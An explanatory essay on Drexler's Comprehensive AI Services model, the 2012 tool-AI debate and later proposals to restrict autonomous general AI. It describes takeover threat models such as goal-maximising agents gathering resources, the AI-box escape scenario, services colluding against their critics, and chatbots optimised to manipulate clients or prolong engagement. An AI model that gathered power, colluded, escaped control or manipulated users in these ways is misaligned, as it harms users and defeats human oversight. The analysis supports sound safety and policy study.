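# Comprehensive AI Services and the case for tool AI in policy proposals, 2023 to 2025

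## What Drexler's 2019 report said and what later campaigns asked for

Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS, is a model of how artificial intelligence could outperform people at almost everything without anyone building a single machine that thinks and acts for itself. Eric Drexler set out the model in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report of about 200 pages for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford. In this model, AI grows as a collection of services, which are tasks that a system performs for a client within limits of time and resources, such as translating a page or steering a car. General intelligence belongs to the collection as a whole because it can produce new services on demand.

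Drexler was best known for writing about nanotechnology, but he had been interested in AI for decades before the report. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, chaired his doctoral committee, and around 1990 the two discussed AI safety and Minsky told him to write up the ideas. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a London talk with the same title as the report, Drexler (2018) blamed procrastination for the long delay. The report began as a series of Google Docs that he circulated between December 2016 and November 2018, largely in response to discussions among people working on AI safety. Because it was written this way, the forty sections overlap, the terminology drifts (he apologises for this in the preface), and in many sections Drexler argues against one particular picture of advanced AI.

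### The picture Drexler opposed

The idea of an "intelligence explosion" goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in the 1960s defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, until human ability was left far behind. Good also recognized that the outcome would depend on whether the machine was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

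By the 2010s the worry about advanced AI had a standard form. Holden Karnofsky (2012) described one version in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which he wrote while assessing the institute, a small group that worked on the problem, for the charity evaluator GiveWell. In this version, somebody may build an artificial general intelligence (AGI) some time in the next 20 to 100 years. An AGI here is a computer vastly more intelligent than people in every relevant way. It has a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, and it chooses the actions it expects to score highest. Because it is so much more capable than people, it can reshape the world to raise its score, and nobody can stop it. The things people value are a tiny part of what a utility function could reward, so unless the builders take great care, the reshaped world has no room for humanity.

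The philosopher Nick Bostrom, a colleague of Drexler's, gave the best-known account of why a machine's exact goal might hardly matter. He argued that a machine can reach almost any open-ended goal more easily if it keeps itself running, improves its own mind and gathers resources. Even a machine with a harmless-sounding goal could therefore end up competing with people for resources.

Drexler called the machine in this story an AGI agent, meaning one general system that modifies itself and pursues goals in the world. He objected to where the idea came from, though he did not claim that such an agent was impossible to build. Theorists who wrote before there was much capable AI to study had modeled it on a human decision maker, the one intelligent thing they knew, but without human values or limits. They still imagined an individual that learns from its own experience, changes itself and persists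 through time. Software need not have any of those features. For example, developers can pool the records of a whole fleet of cars, train one driving system on all of them, and install a fixed copy in each car.

Drexler's 2019 report devotes a section to a theorem that seemed to imply that advanced AI must be an agent. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose choices meet certain conditions of consistency must act as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. This does not show that any sufficiently competent AI will be a maximiser with long-term goals. A system violates the conditions only if its choices are incompatible with every possible utility function. A system that acts once and stops cannot be inconsistent, so it can satisfy the conditions without having any goal beyond the end of its current task.

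Many such systems also do not add up to one large maximiser. There is no standard way to sum the utilities of several agents, and some may have opposed jobs, such as proposing a plan and looking for faults in it. A client who distrusts one system can ask its competitor, but not if the two are really a single agent. Drexler granted that a combination of services could start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it, and he treated this as a real concern.

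### Three steps to general ability

Drexler (2019) presented the positive argument as six questions with one-line answers in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, a set of slides for a workshop in Puerto Rico that January. The argument has three basic steps.

People value an AI system for what it does, such as designing a spacecraft, caring for a patient or proving a theorem, and no single job of this kind needs every possible skill. Large jobs also break down into smaller ones. The software of a self-driving car, for example, has parts for perceiving the road, planning and guiding the vehicle, and each provides a service to the others. Programmers have long built complicated systems this way, defining each part by what it does for the rest and hiding how it does it. Drexler expected this practice to continue after AI passed human level.

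The second step applies the same reasoning to AI research. If advances in AI will gradually automate and speed up all human tasks, they will also automate the parts of AI research that people still do by hand, and each advance will help to produce the next. Drexler called this R&D automation and thought it had already begun. By 2017 programs were searching for better neural network designs and training settings, though people still had to define the range of options to search.

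This loop improves a common stock of methods and components that many separate programs and people use, so no program has to rewrite itself. Good's intelligence explosion could still happen, and quickly. Drexler considered R&D automation the most direct route to it, because building an entire research industry into one agent would make the engineering harder without improving performance.

The reasoning is valid, but it rests on Drexler's opening hypothesis. People who expect an AGI agent can hardly object to that hypothesis, because they already assume that machines will be able to do AI research. The argument's weakness is that it shows AI could take over research piece by piece without showing that the companies doing this will keep the pieces separate.

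The third step goes from automated research to general ability. If AI can do AI research, then developing new services can itself be offered as a service. A client describes a need. One system interprets the request and asks about whatever is unclear, others propose, build and test designs, and others monitor the product in use and upgrade it. Together they can extend to whatever task somebody brings next, and Drexler equates general intelligence with this open-ended capacity to develop new abilities. On the slides, he said that the C in CAIS ("comprehensive") plays the same role as the G in AGI ("general").

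Drexler's argument depends on separating learning from competence. People call a child intelligent for learning fast and an expert intelligent for performing well. The two are hard to separate in humans, but AI developers do it routinely. The training process does the learning, and the product can be fixed software that learns nothing further in use. A system of services might then be able to make almost anything without any single product that can do every task.

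Drexler's model still includes agents. He counted self-driving cars as agents, since they plan and act in the world. In the 2018 talk he deliberately picked a hard case, warfare, and imagined AI that carries out tactics at machine speed while commanders choose among strategic options that other systems prepare. He denied that agents drive the technology's progress. In his view, they are among its products, and developers can build them for bounded jobs or omit them.

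### Language translation

Drexler used machine translation, both in the report and on stage, to show that a system can know a great deal and still do only one thing. A translation system takes in text in one language, produces text in another, and then stops. Mathematically, it is a function that maps one string of characters to another. Yet there is no obvious limit to the knowledge that could help it translate. Translating a chemistry textbook well requires some chemistry, and translating a novel well requires an understanding of human motives. An ideal translator would know nearly everything about the world and use all of that knowledge only to translate text.

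The systems of the time were already moving in that direction. Google had trained its translation network on tens of millions of sentence pairs. Researchers then trained one network to handle 12 language pairs with 278 million parameters, the numbers a network adjusts in training. It used no more parameters than a model for a single pair, and its performance came reasonably close to that of the best single-pair models. The researchers found that sentences with the same meaning clustered together inside the network, whatever their language. The network still only translated, but it seemed to have formed a representation of meaning that was largely independent of any particular language.

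Optimisation is the process of adjusting a system until it scores well. Drexler argued that more of it makes a system less dangerous when the task is bounded, whereas in the agent picture it tends to mean more danger. If developers score a translator on both quality and efficiency, computation used for anything else lowers its score, so stronger optimisation ties the system more tightly to the task. Well-optimised components, he wrote, would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". The training data, scoring and resource limits implicitly bounded the task, so nobody had to define translation formally.

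The translation example works as a counterexample to the assumption that a machine with enough knowledge must also have large ambitions. It is less convincing as a sample of what people will ask AI to do. A translation ends when the text ends and affects the world only through its readers, whereas running a business has no natural stopping point and consists largely of acting on other people. Drexler left open how many tasks resemble translation. He also warned that autonomous corporations could create enormous risks if they applied a similar breadth of understanding to the unconstrained pursuit of profit.

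### The tool AI debate of 2012

Karnofsky had already argued in the same 2012 essay that powerful AI need not be an agent. He called the alternative "tool AI" and gave Google Maps as an example. The program compares possible routes, scores them on things like distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one, which the driver is free to ignore. In his scheme, a tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action would maximize a chosen quantity, given the data. The tool then shows the result to a person in an understandable form, while the agent carries out the action. Karnofsky thought that nearly all existing software let programmers choose to display the action rather than carry it out, that AGI probably would too, and that a general-purpose tool would be extraordinarily useful and far safer than an agent. Some people had told him that developers would build agents anyway to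 win a race for power. He answered that this called for security measures to stop them from launching unsafe agents, which is similar to what campaigners demanded a decade later.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, replied that a machine which only makes suggestions is much easier to describe than to program. A planner that outdoes human experts will produce plans that people cannot check, such as a DNA sequence that supposedly leads to a cure for cancer. Its designers could tell it to favour plans that people understand, but it would then choose explanations for their effect on the reader, which can cause other problems. Yudkowsky borrowed an example about a patient who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine reports that death is certain, so the patient gives up and dies, which ends the disease at no cost. He also disputed that software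 naturally advises and waits. Cars adjust their fuel mixture and trading programs place orders within microseconds, without asking anyone, because human advice is often too slow or too expensive to be worth having. He thought making a tool safe would take much the same specialist skills as making an agent safe.

Drexler's model answers some of these objections better than Karnofsky's. Karnofsky had pictured one general planner that does not act on its plans. With many separate systems, a human who cannot judge the DNA sequence can have several rival systems criticise it. That helps only if the critics do not collude with the planner, and Drexler argued that collusion would be fragile among numerous systems with different training and information and no memory of earlier rounds. The objection about speed is harder to answer. It counts against any scheme in which a person must approve each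 step, though less against Drexler's, which allows fast agents with bounded tasks.

### The proposals of 2023 to 2025

Drexler described his model as mostly a forecast of where AI development was heading and partly a recommendation to keep to that path. From 2023, other writers included similar ideas in their demands for legal limits. Some wanted to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks.

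- **17 November 2023:** The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2023), in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, asked for hard limits on the computation that goes into training a neural network and on the speed at which it runs.
- **5 April 2024:** Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, asked for a ban on building sufficiently capable AI agents that plan over long periods, with strict controls on the resources needed to build them.
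- **7 October 2024:** Miotti, davekasten and Tolga (2024), in *A Narrow Path*, asked for a coordinated global response that would deal with the risk of human extinction from AI for at least 20 years.

By 2025 campaigners were also calling for "tool AI" instead of superintelligence. They used Karnofsky's term more loosely, to mean AI that stays under human control and does not combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence in one system.

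These proposals put the boundary in different places. Aguirre would base it on computation. Cohen and colleagues based it on how far ahead a system can plan, because they doubted that anyone could safely test the most capable planners. Drexler's report offers no such boundary. He wrote that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, which makes a prohibition hard to draft. Yet he also thought it likely that somebody would build AGI "unless actively prevented", and an advocate of a ban could quote that with some justification. Two questions therefore need separate answers: whether the campaigners who drew on the 2019 report used it accurately, and whether its arguments support what they propose.

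## What counts as a tool, a service or an agent

Tools, services and agents overlap, though people often talk as if they were separate kinds of AI. A self-driving taxi, for example, is an agent that provides a service. Whether an argument for services can support a law that favours tools depends on what their authors meant by these words and whether they would classify the same systems the same way.

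### Services

A service, in Drexler's sense, delivers a bounded result to a client, using bounded resources in a bounded time. The client can be a person or another program. Some intelligent systems might act for no outside client, and he thought it made more sense to describe those by their own goals.

The definition places almost no limits on how the system works internally. A service provider can be a neural network that nobody knows how to interpret. It can also be an agent, outperform every human expert and handle a broad range of tasks. Drexler pictured the possible tasks as a space that services cover like tiles on a floor. A broader service is a larger tile, and a gap is a service that nobody has developed yet.

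Engineers can set many of a system's bounds from outside by controlling what information reaches it, how large the model is, how much computing time it gets and whether it remembers anything after a job ends. A system cannot pass on information it never had. If the operator restores it to a saved copy after each job, it cannot build up experience across jobs.

Training adds another kind of bound, as when the translator loses points for using computation on anything but translation. Developers can also deduct points for side effects. Drexler compared the result to vehicle design, in which a racing car cannot carry a busload of passengers and a bus will never set a speed record. Developers can set the deduction for computation above its real price to remove more of what the task does not need.

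An AGI agent differs from the services in CAIS in its structure as well as its goals, because it develops new abilities by changing itself, while in CAIS separate systems develop them. On this account, telling a service from a dangerous agent requires knowing how the developers divided up the work and what they optimised each part to do.

### Tools

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) drew his boundary with a diagram of three overlapping circles for autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and tasks) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He reads AGI as "autonomous general intelligence", the region where all three overlap. When he wrote, he thought that only humans combined all three at a high level.

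Tool AI is any system that lacks at least one of three properties: autonomy, generality and high capability. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous without being general or especially capable. A small language model is general but neither autonomous nor very capable, and AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, is capable but narrow. Systems with two of the properties are more useful and riskier, and Aguirre expected them to take a lot of work to manage. He compared tool AI to a chainsaw, which can still do harm, and systems with all three properties to a pet tiger.

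An appendix to the essay turns the diagram into a grading scheme. A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out tasks of many steps, or complex actions that matter in the real world, without significant human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. Strong generality means a wide scope, success at tasks outside the system's training, and a significant ability to learn new tasks. Strong intelligence means matching human experts at the tasks the system does best or, for a general system, across a broad range of tasks.

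Self-driving cars are strong in autonomy but not in generality. OpenAI's 2023 language model GPT-4 is strong only in generality. Aguirre counted OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 as strong in intelligence. The requirements rise with the number of strong properties, and many involve a safety case, which is a documented argument that a system is safe enough to use.

| Strong properties | Before training | Before release |
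|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Nothing |
| One | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on the risk and the use |
| Two | Registration with a national authority | A safety case that bounds the risk of major harm, plus independent audits |
| Three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees bounded risk and controllability, with an off-switch that nobody can remove |

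Although the essay is about closing gates, the last row is not a ban, because Aguirre sets a much higher bar for "full" AGI than for three strong properties. Full AGI performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts. A system could match ordinary experts across a broad range of work, act by itself and still not be full AGI. The scheme's outright prohibition comes from a separate cap on computing power.

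The essay also gives a positive definition of tool AI in a table of terms, though this definition does not quite match the diagram. Aguirre describes a tool as a system that enhances human abilities and comes with guaranteed control. For control, he requires that people be closely involved in what the system does and not delegate key decisions to it, and that developers guarantee limits on what the system can do where it acts by itself. By a guarantee he means a numerical probability of something going wrong and a reason to believe that number, as engineers provide for aircraft and other equipment whose failures can kill people.

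Ideally the reason would be a mathematical proof, for example that a person can always shut the system down. In 2025 Aguirre thought such proofs were possible for short programs and simple properties, and he hoped AI would extend them to much larger programs.

By the positive definition, a self-driving car with no such guarantee is not yet a tool, although it falls well outside the overlap of the three circles. A system with all three properties might become acceptable if someone could prove it was controllable. Control is therefore partly independent of the three properties, and defining "tool AI" only as "not all three at once" leaves out a good part of what Aguirre asks for.

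### Where the two definitions disagree

Drexler's definition is about how work is organised and what optimisation is for, while Aguirre's is about the properties of a single system. The two often agree, since a fixed program that does one job usually lacks at least one of those properties, but a system can meet either definition without meeting the other.

If a firm hired a brilliant general-purpose agent for an afternoon, with a small budget and no memory afterwards, Drexler could call it a service because the job has limits. Aguirre would find all three properties in it and ask for official approval before anyone trained it. A trading program with no end date and the sole aim of making money could fall into Aguirre's lightest regulated grade, because he lists trading bots as an example of strong autonomy and one that does nothing else could have no other strong property. Drexler, however,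 singled out adaptive agents that maximise money as a particularly difficult problem, because their goal has no natural limit. The program would become more general as it adapted and found new ways to make money, so Aguirre would eventually move it to a higher grade, whereas Drexler's concern applies from the start.

### Five cases

**A translator with superhuman knowledge of the world.** Drexler uses this as an example of a service, and his reasons for calling it one hold however much the translator knows. By Aguirre's criteria, it seems strong only in intelligence, because it takes no actions and has a fixed task. But Aguirre warned against calling language models narrow just because their developers train them to predict words. Predicting text well takes so many different abilities that the training produces a surprisingly general system, and learning to translate every kind of text might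 do the same.

Drexler expected skills far from a system's task to be reliably absent. That is plausible for steering a car, but less so for answering questions about chemistry, since a system that translates chemistry textbooks well already has much of what it needs. Somebody would have to test how much retraining it takes to turn the translator into a general assistant, and neither author specified a minimum amount that would be acceptable.

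**AlphaFold**, a Google DeepMind program that predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, is the clearest of the five cases. It is a service because it takes in a sequence, returns a structure and stops. It is also a tool because it takes no actions and, as Aguirre's example, is strong in intelligence but not in generality. Its developers could train it without permission, though a regulator might ask for a safety case before release.

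Classifying a program clearly does not establish how dangerous it is. In a footnote, Aguirre says that an expert AI system for virology should probably be graded higher even if it is narrow and passive. Drexler regarded services as neutral between good and bad uses, and he expected them to help people who intend harm. A biology program can fit both definitions and still help someone make a weapon.

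**A chatbot that only answers questions.** Suppose the chatbot has expert knowledge of most subjects but cannot browse the web or run programs. Aguirre wants people to have passive question-answerers like this. With strong generality and intelligence, it would need registration and audits. However, his test for autonomy also covers systems that could easily be made autonomous. Language models are easy to convert because a short program can carry out the commands they write and feed the results back as the next question. Aguirre thought it 90 per cent likely that known techniques of this kind, rather than bigger models or new ideas, would bring AI to human level at pursuing goals.

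The grade then depends heavily on who can get the model. A company can at least look for customers who are turning the model into an agent if it runs the model on its own servers, but not if it publishes the model for anyone to download. Aguirre wanted regulators to assume that people will strip any removable safeguard from a widely available model, and on that assumption the same chatbot could have all three properties.

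A chatbot looks like a service in Drexler's sense because each answer comes to an end, but what its developers rewarded also matters. Drexler mentions XiaoIce, a chatbot trained to form supportive emotional relationships with people and to make conversations last as long as possible. Its replies are short, but achieving those aims can involve months of conversation with the same person.

He separated two ways of optimising advice. Developers can reward advice for how well it would work if the client followed it, or they can reward whatever gets the best result overall, which includes persuading the client to follow it. Only the second encourages manipulation. Two chatbots with identical abilities could differ only in how their advice was optimised, and counting their strong properties would not reveal the difference.

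A programmer gives a coding agent a code base and a written brief, leaves it to work and reads the result the next day. This looks like a service because there is a client, a task and a deadline. Whether it is one also depends on its other limits, since Drexler expected a job to be bounded in scope of action, resources and permissible side effects as well as time. An agent with a deadline but also a company credit card and free use of the internet is limited only in time. Drexler also imagined components that training had stripped of irrelevant skills. An agent that runs on a general language model may have a narrow job but still has broad skills.

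Aguirre's table of terms gives advanced coding assistants as an example of tool AI, and it also allows for competent agents that are narrow and controllable. An assistant that suggests the next few lines of code easily fits the category. A coding agent that works for a day is clearly autonomous by his test, and if it writes code as well as an expert, it is also strong in intelligence. It therefore has two of the properties if the regulator grades the coding product, and possibly a third, generality, if the regulator grades the underlying model. The essay does not say whether to grade the product or the model.

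The conditions for control are hard to meet here. Nobody is closely involved while the agent works, so control depends on whether the choices it makes in a day count as key decisions. Choosing a variable name surely does not, but deleting a database might. The developers would also have to give a probability that the agent keeps to its brief. Aguirre points out that if a task has 20 steps and all of them must go right, each step must be 97 per cent reliable for the agent to finish correctly just half the time. By the same arithmetic, an agent that takes 1,000 steps in a day, with a 99.9 per cent chance of following its instructions on each one, has only about a 37 per cent chance of following them all day, assuming the steps are independent.

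Drexler considered a version of the case in which a team of agents runs a research project. Theorists had used curing cancer as an example of a goal that would be unsafe to give to an AGI agent, since stealing resources or kidnapping people for experiments might help to achieve it. Drexler replied that it is hard to imagine developers treating all of cancer research as one task for one system. Different systems would develop techniques, run experiments, model biology and compare proposals. People would still oversee investment, experiments on living subjects and clinical use, as laws and institutional rules usually require.

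On that description, the project is a large collection of services. It is much harder to classify if the agents also choose the questions, assign jobs to one another and share a memory that lasts for months. Each job might still be small and finite while the project continues indefinitely. Drexler accepted that a combination of services could do everything an AGI agent does. His main protection against agents secretly colluding was to make them different from one another, and a team of copies of one model has much less of that protection.

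Aguirre has to decide what counts as the system. He approves of composite systems that are both very general and very capable only as a whole, with no component close to AGI, provided that people can follow how the parts work together. A composite system could therefore have all three properties when none of its components does. His rule for computing power is to count every calculation that contributed to an output, including the work of other models. He has no equivalent rule for adding up autonomy or generality, and it is hard to see what one would look like.

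### Why the boundary is blurred

Drexler's remark that "no bright line" separates safe services from unsafe AGI agents comes at the end of a chapter on why such agents would offer little extra value. The remark follows from his own model, because if services can include building any AI system, they can include building an AGI agent. He described AGI as a possible branch off the path of automated research.

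The coding agent could gradually change from a service into something else. Its owner might extend the job from a day to a week, then let it renew automatically. The agent could then keep its notes from one job to the next, suggest its own tasks, start on them without waiting for approval and rewrite the tools it works with. Each change is small and has an ordinary commercial reason. By the end the agent has open-ended goals and improves itself, but no single step stopped it from being a service.

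Drexler also said, when discussing the risks of his model, that no bright line separates agents from non-agents, or a system that deliberately maximises something from one whose habits come from blind selection. A group of services might drift into agent-like behaviour because the versions that behaved that way happened to survive. He concluded that researchers should study both how to design stable systems and how risky agents behave, but he did not propose a definition to settle the matter. He also thought that a better understanding of the risks would widen the range of designs known to be safe, so a sensible boundary today might be too strict later.

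Aguirre admits in a footnote that his circles have a similar difficulty. Pushing very hard on any one property tends to raise the others, and it may be especially hard to build an extremely general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. His account of recent AI suggests one reason. People using earlier language models mostly took actions themselves, largely because the models were not competent enough to be trusted with complicated ones. As models become more competent, people give them longer tasks, which increases their autonomy.

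To resist this, he suggests that developers could deliberately train systems to be poor at planning ahead, or build question-answerers that avoid questions about what to do. Either would make the product worse at things customers want. It is therefore hard to keep a system just outside the middle of the diagram, because ordinary improvements to a system with two strong properties push it towards having all three.

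### Drawing a legal line anyway

Legislators often draw sharp lines across things that vary by degrees. Countries set speed limits and voting ages even though no exact speed makes driving dangerous and no exact age makes a person mature. These rules stop some careful drivers and exclude some sensible teenagers, but most people accept that in exchange for rules everyone can understand. The lack of a sharp line in Drexler's model is therefore a weak argument against having one in law.

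The comparison is less reassuring about measurement, because autonomy and generality, unlike speed, have no agreed units. Aguirre's definitions rely on words such as "significant", "easily" and "quite limited". Courts do apply vague terms, such as "reasonable care" in negligence law, but usually one case at a time and after someone has suffered harm. That is a poor way to prevent a disaster that might be irreversible.

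Aguirre recognises much of this and proposes different measures for different problems. For prohibitions, he wants definitions to be as precise as possible, so he proposes limiting computing power, which inspectors can count. He admits that computing power is only a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk. For systems with all three properties, he would start with strict liability, which makes developers responsible for harm even if they were not careless, as courts and regulators already do with the transport of explosives and poisons.

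A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system is weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. "Weak" means roughly below expert level at its intended tasks, and "narrow" means designed for a fixed and limited set of tasks. "Passive" means that the system can do very little without direct human involvement, even after modest modification. If it is unclear whether a system qualifies, its developer stays under the stricter liability. That seems fair, since the developer knows the most about the system and can choose to build one that more clearly qualifies. The rule would also discourage some useful and harmless products, and Aguirre says he hopes it will discourage full AGI.

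Somebody still has to judge the developer's claim, and the five cases suggest that a statute would first have to specify whether it applies to the general model or the finished product, how much modification counts as modest, and when several agents count as one system. Otherwise, a company could get approval for a passive chatbot and a narrow coding product that run on the same model, and a customer could then combine them into something no official had assessed.

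Drexler's limits would be easier to inspect in some ways. An official can check an agent's deadline, budget, memory and network access without understanding the neural network inside. Drexler listed such controls as options and did not claim that any would be sufficient. But the customer can order the same job again, and a one-day limit achieves little if the agent resumes work each morning from the previous day's notes.

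## The policy advice in the 2019 report and in Drexler's later writing

Drexler wanted developers to keep building services. In the 2019 report he gave guidelines for researchers, recommended preparations for defence and considered who might end up holding the technology, but he did not propose a law. In later essays he turned to rivalry between great powers. Campaigners for legal limits can use some of this advice, but parts of it conflict directly with what they want.

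### Guidelines that follow the direction of the field

In a short chapter, Drexler discussed how his advice to keep building services fits his forecast that the field was heading that way. He called this fortunate because people adopt safety measures more readily when the measures suit what they are already doing. He wrote that guidelines based on the model could make the path to superintelligent-level AI safer "without seeking to impede the momentum of competitive AI development".

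That sentence makes the report harder to cite in support of a ban. The advice also depends on the forecast that developers will build services anyway, in which case they give up little by following it. If AGI agents turn out to be easier to build or more profitable, developers would have to forgo those advantages to keep to services, and the guidelines would have to work against the momentum that Drexler wanted them to follow.

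In a later chapter he sketched what interim guidelines might contain. They should place "little burden" on practitioners, he argued, because AI research at the time posed no catastrophic risk. He wrote of researchers adopting the guidelines and did not mention legal enforcement. The guidelines would explain why the work was safe and preserve the habits that helped keep it safe. They would also get developers and safety researchers used to revising rules together before anyone needed stricter ones.

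Most of the habits were ordinary good engineering practice. Developers try many designs on many tasks, which teaches them what kinds of surprise to expect. They build each product for a bounded task and test it before release. They assemble large systems from distinct parts, and they keep the systems that develop AI separate from the products. Drexler thought following them would contribute to safety in more dangerous situations but would not ensure it.

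He also expected developers to meet modest surprises from AI before enormous ones, which would give them small failures to learn from. Low-power nuclear chain reactions came before nuclear explosions, and small aircraft crashed before large ones. But he added that change could come at unprecedented speed if computers are already fast enough for broadly superhuman performance and only the software is missing. Elsewhere in the report he argued that affordable computers probably were fast enough, which makes the history of aircraft less reassuring.

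### Defences before dangerous agents

Somebody might build an AGI agent despite the guidelines, and Drexler wanted the world to have strong defences before that happened. He began with Bostrom's argument that a superintelligent machine could acquire "superpowers" in areas such as hacking, strategy and technology development. By Bostrom's definition, an agent has a superpower only if its abilities in that area substantially exceed those of the rest of civilisation combined. An agent could therefore outdo every human hacker and still have no superpower, if other people already had AI services of similar ability.

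If services reach a superintelligent level before AGI agents appear, people can use them to prepare without interference from such agents. Drexler suggested starting with design contests in which some AI systems plan attacks and others plan defences. The simulations would make generous assumptions about how well the attackers' methods work but give the defenders far more resources, to find out what the defenders need to win by a wide margin. People would build the winning defences in advance. Surveillance would then limit the physical capabilities of any untrusted party, and security services would block threats as they developed.

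Many separate services can design and carry out security policy without anyone having to solve AGI alignment, the problem of giving an AGI agent goals that suit people. Drexler preferred this approach to an older idea in which one AGI agent with human values takes control of the world and looks after everyone. He thought people would never agree on a definition of those values or trust a machine to apply them, and that powerful states might well attack before the agent took control.

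Drexler's plan is very incomplete, as he admitted. He offered it as an abstract sketch and set aside how rival governments would agree on it. It deals with agents that try to take over by physical means, so it would help less against agents that persuade or bribe people. Surveillance good enough to limit every untrusted party would also give great power to whoever ran it. Drexler conceded that crude security measures might require strong interventions or strict limits on people's physical resources, though he hoped that better design would allow milder measures.

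Drexler accepted restrictions, but in this plan they apply to threatening physical capabilities, and superintelligent-level AI helps enforce them. Campaigns for legal limits mostly want to restrict the AI itself. A ban that covered superintelligent-level services would remove the means by which Drexler hoped to make the world safe.

### Who would hold the technology

Drexler considered the "box" scenario, common in earlier writing on AI safety, a poor guide to the real situation. In this scenario, a powerful AI runs on a computer with no outside connections while human guards decide whether to let it out. Many groups do AI research, and any design they produce is software that people can train and run as often as they like, for different purposes. He found it hard to imagine that one box would hold more AI ability than the world outside it.

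The chapter "Competitive AI capabilities will not be boxed" is about whether one confined system could hold most of the world's AI capacity, though its title could be mistaken for a claim that no law can contain AI. Drexler warned that "absent systemic constraints" the technology would let people build systems that are radically unsafe or serve abhorrent purposes. A supporter of restrictions could fairly quote that warning, although Drexler added that people could also build equally capable systems to keep dangerous ones in check.

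If AI ability spreads this widely, preparing defences without opposition becomes harder. Hostile groups would get superintelligent-level services at about the same time as everyone else, and could start planning attacks while the defenders were still running their contests. Defenders might still win because a large coalition can mobilise more resources than a hidden group, but that advantage disappears if the hostile party is a major state.

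Drexler did not predict how widely the technology would spread. Automated research could remain divided among many companies and universities. But private tools and large corporate resources favour the biggest organisations, and if progress speeds up steeply, a leader's tools could put it far ahead of everyone else. Neither outcome would force a change in how the work is organised, because even a dominant company can run its research as a collection of separate services.

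Drexler saw policy uses for both concentrating AI abilities and dividing them. Concentration makes central control easier, while dividing complementary abilities among several organisations can make them depend on one another and reveal more of what they are doing. He recommended neither, so campaigners for a single international laboratory and campaigners for breaking up the largest companies can both find some support in the report. He was more definite about which research to advance first, including models that predict what people would approve of and methods for detecting bad actors.

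### What language models changed

The 2019 report appeared a month before OpenAI's paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. Drexler reassessed the report in 2023, after the release of GPT-4. He thought its general picture was still right, although he had expected specialised systems, and language models were instead providing many different services with one general technology.

Drexler thought that a language model, which can imitate many kinds of character, could readily act out a dangerous agent, whether or not doing so made sense as a plan. General agents also looked easier to build than he had supposed in 2019. He still saw no persuasive reason to build powerful ones, but he now thought developers probably would. He expected the main threat to come from people who were careless, malicious or hungry for power.

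Drexler reaffirmed CAIS as the safer way to develop AI but left out the chapters on defence, centralisation and guidelines, so he neither withdrew nor renewed the call for rules that place little burden on developers. But his original reason for keeping the burden light had weakened. In 2019 he could say that current systems posed no catastrophic risk. By 2023 he thought that language models had made the risks of AI services more pressing, which is a reason to accept more burdensome rules.

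### A late change of course

From 2024 Drexler developed his ideas on defence in *AI Prospects*, a newsletter about the options that advanced AI could create. Its essays are mostly about what great powers could do once AI lets them design, produce and deploy complicated systems very quickly and on a huge scale. *About the Author* lists his current post as senior research fellow at RAND Europe, a policy research institute, where he works on the geopolitics of AI.

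In July 2024 Drexler wrote about "structured transparency", arrangements that reveal particular facts to an outsider while protecting other secrets. He later listed some of the methods in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*. Software can automatically remove secret material or limit how often an inspector asks questions. Access can be limited to set times, or require permission from several parties. Rival states could use such methods to check each other's weapons without revealing the designs.

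In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, dated 9 December 2024, Drexler (2024) explained when governments might use these tools. He expected governments to keep competing in the near term and wanted analysts to prepare plans for a "pivot" late in the process, before a crisis. The plans would cover defensive weapons, verification and how each country might come to see its interests differently. Meanwhile, experts from rival countries could hold unofficial talks. When the risks became too obvious to ignore, leaders would already have workable plans, including some they had never asked for.

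Drexler said he was not yet advocating the change of course. In a footnote he wrote that proposing to reverse current trends "would be unrealistic", though he thought some adjustments were possible and desirable. The remark is about competitive national strategies in general, but it would also apply to most proposals for an early halt, since those require governments to reverse current trends at once.

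In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* (8 May 2025), Drexler explained why governments might eventually change their minds. No state can know how fast AI will advance, what its rival has built in secret or how their systems would perform in a war. In 2023 the United States discovered Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation that had been inside critical American infrastructure for years. Even a clear lead would be dangerous, because a nuclear power that expected to lose might strike first. Drexler mentioned a nuclear explosion high above the coast, which could wreck the electronics in data centres far inland without directly killing anyone.

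Drexler suggested that rivals begin with joint work on verification, safety standards and defensive uses of AI, which he expected to benefit them all whatever happened later. He was less encouraging about controlling access to computing power, because more efficient algorithms keep reducing how much developers need. In 2019 he had expected large-scale computing power to be critical for staying competitive. The two views are compatible, since more efficient algorithms let laggards match last year's systems while leaders still gain from having more computing power.

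### The sums behind cooperation

*Coercive Cooperation* (Drexler, 2025), published two weeks later on 22 May 2025, put illustrative numbers on the choice facing two great powers. If both cooperate on defence, each gains 95. If one seeks domination while the other cooperates, the first gains 100 and the second loses 100. If both seek domination, neither can predict its own result, which could range from a gain of 100 to a loss of 100.

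Suppose winning such a race is worth 100 and losing it is worth −100. For a state with probability *p* of winning, the expected value of racing is then 100*p* − 100(1 − *p*), which is more than 95 only if *p* is above 97.5 per cent. If Drexler is right about the uncertainties, no government could justify being that confident of winning.

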